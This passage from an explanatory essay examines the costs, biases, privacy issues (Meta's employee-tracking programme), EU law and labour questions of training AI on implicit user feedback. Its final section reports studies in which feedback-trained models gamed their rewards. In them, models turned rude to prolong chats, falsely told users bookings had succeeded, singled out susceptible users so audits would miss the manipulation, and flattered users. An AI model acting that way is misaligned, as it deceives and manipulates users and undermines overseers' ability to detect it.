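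Every decoder described so far learned from examples whose answers were already known. Cui and colleagues used the taxi's known rewards and their own notes on people's gestures, Chang and colleagues used ratings they required workers to give, and Xu and colleagues used a game with an obvious right move. Zhang and colleagues spent about an hour and a half with each participant to collect ratings of 130 images, before discarding any.

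These labels are explicit feedback, or knowledge that the researchers already had. Implicit feedback can therefore reduce the number of labels needed, but it still requires some. A company might pay for 10,000 ratings, train a decoder on them, and apply the decoder to a hundred million unrated mouse movements. This saves money if the decoder stays accurate for long enough. A redesigned page or a new group of users could change how people move the mouse, and the company would have to buy more labels to check whether the decoder is still accurate.

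Chat logs seem to be an exception, because a language model can recognize a complaint without special training, so the collector pays for computation instead of labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues still needed human annotators to check their models' decisions, and they ran their full experiment on only a few models because it required so much computation.

The cost of reading a log with a language model is the number of tokens multiplied by the price per token. At a hypothetical price of $0.50 per million tokens, reading a 2,000-token conversation costs $0.001, and reading a million such conversations costs $1,000.

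Finding a usable complaint costs more than reading one conversation, because most conversations don't contain one. If a quarter of conversations include a complaint and 47.9% of complaints pass the filter, as they did for Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the model has to read about 8.4 conversations per usable complaint, which costs 0.84 cents. If the model also misses nearly two-thirds of the complaints, as GPT-4o-mini missed feedback in the test by Liu and colleagues, the price rises to about 2.3 cents. That is still far less than paying a person to read the log.

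### How many weak signals equal one rating?

A cheap signal can be poor value if it contains very little information. One way to compare signals is to measure them in bits. Suppose a collector wants to know which of two replies a user preferred, and thinks at first that either is equally likely. A signal that is right with probability p provides

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

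H is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains after the signal. The information a signal provides ranges from zero bits for a coin toss to one bit for a signal that is always right. The 64% accuracy that Chang and colleagues achieved gives 0.057 bits, and an explicit label that is right 90% of the time gives 0.531 bits. The ratio of the first to the second, r, is 0.108, so one such label provides about as much information as nine of the weaker signals.

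Now let F be the fixed cost of implicit collection, including the labels that train the decoder. Let c_i be the cost of each implicit observation and c_e the cost of each explicit label. Collecting N implicit observations costs F + c_i N. Getting the same number of bits from explicit labels takes rN labels and costs r c_e N. Implicit collection is therefore cheaper when

N > F / (r c_e − c_i).

If c_i is at least r c_e, implicit collection never becomes cheaper, however much the company collects.

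Suppose, using invented prices, that F is $20,000, an implicit observation costs $0.001 and an explicit label costs $1. The threshold is then 20,000 / (0.108 − 0.001), or about 187,000 observations. At that point, either method costs about $20,200, since the same information would take about 20,200 labels. Raising the cost of an implicit observation to $0.0084 moves the threshold only to about 201,000. The fixed cost and the accuracy matter far more. A laboratory with 59 workers would never collect 187,000 observations, but a popular chatbot could do so very quickly.

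Brain signals do worse under this formula. If a technician costs $30 an hour and a participant $15, a session with the fastest dry headset costs $22.50, since fitting, cleaning and 15 minutes of recording take about half an hour. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the session yields 600 reactions at 3.75 cents each. Paying a participant to press a key for every move costs about 0.6 cents per move. If right and wrong moves are equally common, the accuracy figures from Xu and colleagues imply that each brain reaction provides about 2.5 times as much information as a key press. A reaction is therefore worth about 1.6 cents, less than half of what it costs, so the headset never pays for itself at these prices.

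Half an hour of fitting may be well worth it for someone who can neither speak nor type, because explicit labels from them may be very hard or impossible to get. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for people with speech or motor impairments, such as those caused by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles.

### When more data doesn't help

The figure of 187,000 assumes that bits from different observations add up. This is reasonable if each observation concerns a different pair of replies and the training method uses all the information. The figure is too low if the collector uses repeated observations to judge the same pair. A majority vote among nine signals that are each right 64% of the time is right only 81% of the time, and it takes 21 signals to reach 90%, the accuracy of one explicit label. With 21 signals instead of nine, the threshold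 in the example rises to about 429,000.

Even this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that one signal's being wrong makes the next no more likely to be wrong. Real errors tend to come in groups. In the data from Chang and colleagues, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, or about 40 tasks each. If one of them habitually rests her mouse on the left-hand reply, she makes the same mistake again and again. A standard correction from survey research says that, when estimating an average, n observations are worth only

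n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number from each person and ρ is the correlation between one person's errors. With m = 40 and an invented ρ of 0.1, a thousand observations are worth about 200. The boredom that weakens error-related potentials would have a similar effect, because it spoils many reactions from the same session.

Recruiting more people solves that problem if their habits differ. It doesn't help with a systematic bias, which pushes most people's signals in the same direction. Suppose each observation equals the true value θ plus a shared bias b and a random error with variance σ². The average of n independent observations then has an expected squared error of

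b² + σ²/n.

More data shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change b². The tendency to click whatever is at the top of the page is a bias of this kind.

An overall accuracy figure can hide such a bias. Suppose people linger over longer replies, whatever their quality. In 80% of comparisons this does little harm, and the signal is right 70% of the time. In the other 20%, the worse reply is much longer, and the signal is right only 40% of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%, the same as before. But in that 20%, a majority vote of nine signals is right about 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. As the company collects more signals, it becomes more certain that people prefer the worse reply, and it trains its chatbot to be long-winded.

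Brain signals also have a bias. In Maze, the decoder used by Xu and colleagues recognised 77% of errors in which the program moved to the wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. Nine of the ten mistakes it detected most reliably were wrong moves. A robot that learned from such signals might learn to avoid wrong actions sooner than it learned to stop standing idle. The gap is small, but more recording would not close it.

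To find a bias like this, a collector has to compare the decoded signals with judgements from another source. That usually means asking people to rate a random sample, and asking again whenever the product or its users change.

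## What can collection cost people besides time and attention?

Implicit feedback is sometimes a reaction to a mistake that has already done damage. A robot vacuum's owner scowls only after it hits something, and although the scowl may take none of her time, the chair leg is still scratched. Collecting implicit feedback can also deprive people of privacy, the value of the feedback they supply, and honest treatment by a machine that benefits from their reactions.

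### Living with the errors

Users encounter more errors than a collector records. Suppose half of a chatbot's bad replies draw a complaint, and a model searching the log finds 36% of those complaints, the share of feedback that GPT-4o-mini found in a study by Liu and colleagues. Users then receive 1 / (0.5 × 0.36), or about 5.6, bad replies for each complaint that reaches the training data. If each bad reply wastes 30 seconds, users lose about 46 hours for every thousand complaints collected.

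If a company merely records what happens with a product it would have released in the same state, users would have met these errors anyway, so they cancel out of C₁ − C₀. But if the company makes the product worse for some people in order to learn, the added errors remain in the difference. The reordering experiment by Joachims and colleagues gave some searchers a worse list, and Cursor tries out each new version of Tab on its users. A company may also release a product earlier because it expects users' complaints to help it fix the faults.

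The alternative is to pay people to test it. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations and a new version, unknown to the company, fails in 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations with each version, where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. The table assumes that a paid rater spends two minutes on each conversation and that a failure costs a user five minutes.

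| Who tests the new version | Conversations per version | Extra failures that users meet | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | 3,800 | None | About 250 hours, paid |
| Users, if every failure shows in the log | 3,800 | 76 | About 6 hours, unpaid |
| Users, if half the failures show | 8,100 | 162 | About 13.5 hours, unpaid |

On these invented numbers, testing on users takes far less of people's time, because users would have had the conversations anyway, while raters have them only for the test. This is a good argument for experimenting on users when failures are minor and easy to undo, but not when a chatbot gives out drug doses. In a car with driver assistance, each extra signal might be another moment when the driver had to grab the wheel. The raters also agreed to take part, whereas most users don't know they are in a test.

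Errors also affect some users more than others. Koenecke and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from five large technology companies and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old now, but people whom any voice assistant mishears more often have to repeat themselves more, so they supply more than their share of the corrections. They also have the most to gain if the assistant learns from them, though a system that waits for thousands of customers to make the same correction may be slow to learn from a small group.

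### Meta's record of its employees' work

A person can lose privacy even if the machine makes no errors. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees about the Model Capability Initiative, software that would record how they used their work computers. It would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, according to a memo seen by Reuters and described in Roytburg (2026), *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. Meta wanted its AI agents to get better at tasks like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

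These recordings are behaviour traces, not reactions to anything an AI system did. The case is still a good test of the claim that collection places no burden on people who are just going about their business, because Meta made almost exactly that claim. According to a memo quoted in TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*, employees could help Meta's models get better "simply by doing their daily work".

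The software ran on a list of approved apps and websites, including Gmail, Google Chat and a programming editor, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*. A pop-up prompted employees to enable it, but they had no real choice. When one asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that "there is no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop".

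Meta employees worried that MCI would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that the company would use the data to build systems that could replace them. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap MCI, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that MCI also drained laptop batteries, and that several employees found it greatly increased their internet use at home.

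In May, Meta laid off 8,000 people, about a tenth of its staff. The same month, Reuters reported that MCI was gathering more data than Meta had first disclosed and storing it unencrypted, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* (2026).

In June, Meta made concessions that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and let some ask to leave the programme. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program* lists who qualified to ask: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who handled sensitive material, and people who often couldn't plug in their laptops. Objecting to MCI was apparently not enough. Employees also had to remember to pause the recording before opening something private, such as a bank statement.

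On 18 June, Meta found that MCI's data was visible to staff across the company. Engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it didn't work, and on 22 June an engineer warned colleagues that the databases were still exposed. The databases held private conversations, transcriptions and data about employees' performance, according to Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Meta then suspended MCI. Stephane Kasriel, the vice president in charge, said Meta would restart it only when confident in its data protection, and that the company had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value.

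In mid-September, Business Standard reported that MCI was still suspended, two months after Meta halted it. Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme came back. The company hadn't explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on that data.

### How much did the safeguards protect?

Meta took some precautions. It limited MCI to listed apps on company devices and excluded employees' phones. It said it would use the data only to train AI. According to Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents*, managers were to have no access to the data, and it was not for performance reviews. In May, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that no humans were reviewing the recordings and that the software removed content as far as possible, according to DIGIT. Meta had long been able to monitor its work computers. After the leak, it said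 it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

All of this may be true, and if so, the actual harm was fairly small. But most of these promises were about what Meta intended to do with the data and couldn't protect anyone from a database with the wrong permissions. Stripping out content evidently hadn't removed the private conversations. Removing names might not have been enough either, because companies already use typing rhythm and mouse movements to identify people, as Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* points out.

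The petition is weaker evidence about what employees in general thought. If 8,000 people were a tenth of the staff, about 72,000 remained, and 1,800 signatures is 2.5% of that. The share among the US employees MCI covered must have been higher, and some people probably didn't want to sign a protest during layoffs. One worker told the BBC that many employees supported improving Meta's AI but objected to how the company had introduced the tracking, according to GMX (2026). If so, asking employees first might have avoided much of the trouble.

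Collection probably took almost no extra time or attention from most employees most of the time, so the memo was more or less right about that. People still objected because they had no choice about being recorded, which C₁ − C₀ doesn't measure.

The best technical reply to the privacy objection is to keep the recordings away from the company. In federated learning, each device computes an adjustment to the model from its own user's data and sends only the adjustment, which the company combines with everyone else's. The combined result can still reveal something about one person, so engineers limit how much any user can change it and add random noise. The aim is differential privacy, which in its simplest form requires that, for any set S of possible trained models,

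P(model in S | her data included) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S | her data left out),

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including her data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. An outsider who studies the finished model therefore learns very little about whether she took part, let alone what she typed.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes how Google does something like this for the word predictions in its phone keyboard. With this approach, Meta would have had no central store of screenshots to expose. But the noise hides rare behaviour along with private details, and engineers find it harder to diagnose a problem in data they can't look at. The approach also gives employees no more say in whether to take part.

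### What European law forbids at work

MCI covered only US employees. TechRadar notes that American companies generally have to do little more than tell staff about such monitoring, while European labour and privacy rules are much stricter. The European Union has also banned one kind of implicit feedback almost entirely from workplaces and schools.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

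The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The article containing the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from such data. Inferring the same feeling can therefore be legal or illegal depending on the data used. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted.

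| What a system does with an employee's signals | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers annoyance from her face or voice | Yes |
| Infers stress from the way she types | Yes |
| Infers annoyance from the words she types | No, because the text isn't biometric data |
| Detects that she is smiling, and infers nothing from it | No |
| Detects that she is tired | No, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state |
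| Learns from her keystrokes how people use menus | No, because it infers no emotion |
| Detects her brain's response to a robot's mistake | Unclear |

The ban therefore wouldn't apply to MCI as Meta described it, so any limits would have to come from other European rules, such as those on data protection. The ban also wouldn't stop a company from training a chatbot on its employees' written complaints. It would probably stop a warehouse from using a robot that reads workers' faces to learn whether they are pleased with it, because the Act lists satisfaction as an emotion.

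A manufacturer might object that its robot doesn't classify emotions because, like the network Cui and colleagues trained, it estimates only how good its last action was. That argument seems weak for a frown, because the estimate works only if the frown reflects how the worker felt. It is stronger for an error-related potential, because noticing a mistake isn't obviously an emotion.

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. An employer can't justify general monitoring of stress as a safety measure, and a system to detect burnout or depression at work doesn't count as medical. A call centre can track anger in its customers' voices, for example to help employees deal with angry callers, but not in its employees' voices. The Commission would also allow emotion recognition for an employee's own training if the results don't reach the people who decide on her pay or promotion. Systems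 built solely for scientific research fall outside the Act, so a university could run something like the dance study.

Emotion recognition is mostly legal in the EU outside work and education. The AI Act classes it as high-risk, which brings extra duties for those who build and use it. Anyone who uses it must also tell the people exposed to it.

Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban in the Act's preamble. The first is that the science is shaky, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express an emotion the same way. The participants who smiled when a robot got its dance wrong are a small example. The second is the imbalance of power between employers and employees.

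The ban has no exception for consent, which is a real drawback. A worker who would like her robot to slow down when she looks frustrated can't have that, even if nobody else ever sees the data. But Meta's pop-up suggests why lawmakers might distrust consent at work, since an employee who depends on her salary may feel she has to click "yes" to whatever the company installs. A narrower rule could have allowed systems that process the data on the spot and then delete it, but inspectors would have had to check how each one works.

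### Is it unpaid work?

Zuckerberg also gave staff an economic argument for MCI. He told them that models learn from watching smart people do things, and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the people it could otherwise get to do such tasks. The recordings would replace work that Meta would have had to buy, and he expected the recordings to be better. Roytburg writes that OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors for samples of real work from their previous jobs around the same time.

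In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) contrast two views of data. The first treats data as capital, a by-product of people using a product, which belongs to whichever company collects it. They favour the second, which treats data as labour that people should be paid for. They argue that payment would encourage people to supply more and better data, and would give them a source of income and dignity if AI takes over other work. They attribute the lack of payment partly to a few large platforms that are such dominant buyers of data that they can pay nothing.

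Implicit feedback is the hardest case for this view, because the word "exhaust" fits a scowl fairly well. People scowl without effort, and paying them for it would mostly produce fake scowls. But people are often paid for things that take them no effort, such as the use of land they own, so a lack of effort doesn't settle who should get the money.

Companies can reply that they already give users better products in return for their data, often free of charge. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked people how much money they would accept to give up various online services. The median was about $48 for a month without Facebook and $17,530 for a year without search engines. The second figure comes from hypothetical choices and seems rather high, but even a tenth of it would be generous compensation for data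 about users' clicks.

This is a strong reply, but it compares the wrong things. Those sums measure what the whole service is worth to its users, including the parts that don't depend on their data. A fair comparison would weigh what the data adds to the company's income against what it adds to the product, and only the company has those figures. The reply also doesn't apply to people who supply data but don't use the product. Meta did pay the employees it recorded, but it had set their salaries before it decided on the recording.

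One person's data is also worth almost nothing to a company that collects it from many people. If the company averages n independent observations, losing one raises the expected squared error from random noise by a factor of n/(n − 1). That is an increase of about 1% with 100 observations and about 0.0001% with a million. A user who threatens to withhold her clicks therefore has no bargaining power, although the company would have no data if everyone did the same. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest that people might organise something like trade unions for data. The petition at Meta was a rough example of such collective pressure, and it won a pause button, but the suspension came only after a leak.

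Payments would probably be small in any case. If a chatbot company gained $500 million a year from the reactions of 500 million users and gave them all of it, each would get a dollar a year, and the cost of identifying and paying everyone might use up much of that. It may make more sense to tax the gain or spend it on the product. But a small group with rare skills could earn much more per person, and Zuckerberg's remarks suggest he thought Meta's employees were such a group.

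### Machines that provoke the reaction

The reactions described so far were by-products of a machine doing something else. But a machine rewarded for a reaction can also learn to cause it, whether or not that helps the person.

Suppose a chatbot gets one point for every further message a user sends, because engaged users seem to be satisfied. If a complete answer leads to 0.3 further messages on average, and an answer that leaves out a crucial step leads to 1.2, training will favour the incomplete answer. This is worse than an ordinary bias, such as the tendency to click the top result, because training selects the replies that the bias favours most, and the error matters more as training continues.

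Pang and colleagues (2023) tested several such rewards in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used logs of the public talking to BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, to train classifiers that predicted whether a user would write back to a reply, how long the message would be, and whether it would be positive. The chatbot then generated several candidate replies and chose the one with the best predicted response. People who compared the results preferred some of the new versions to the original. But choosing replies that would lead to longer conversations also made the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly, while choosing those that would lead to positive reactions made it less so. Rudeness does get people to write back, so the classifier predicted users' behavior correctly but favored replies that nobody wanted from a chatbot.

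Training models to get positive reactions isn't safe either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users in settings such as talking about personal problems and booking travel. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. When a booking failed, for example, a model would claim it had gone through, so the user was pleased when she gave her rating.

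Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with the rest. A model that can identify those users can increase its total reward by manipulating them, without reducing the reward it gets from anyone else. This targeting also makes the problem easy to miss, because a company that reads a random sample of 100 conversations will see only about two with susceptible users. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another model to filter out bad examples. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models became manipulative in subtler ways.

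This experiment used explicit ratings from users played by other language models, which may have been easier to fool than people are. A milder problem soon occurred with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. The update also included other changes, so the ratings may not be the only cause. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

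Han and colleagues found a similar problem in 2025 with another explicit signal, the hearts users give Meta AI's replies. Training on predicted hearts raised the number of hearts by 28% in a live test, but the model also learned to attract hearts in ways that didn't improve its replies, so they had to balance this reward against others.

Implicit feedback can reward flattery, even though people don't choose to give it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its replies more highly and said they were more willing to use it again. If people do return, a company that counts return visits will reward the same flattery even if it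 collects no ratings.

Cursor could tell that Composer was asking needless questions because the share of replies containing edits fell. When a user slowly becomes more certain that her sister is in the wrong, the logs show no comparable change, and her recorded reactions look like satisfaction.
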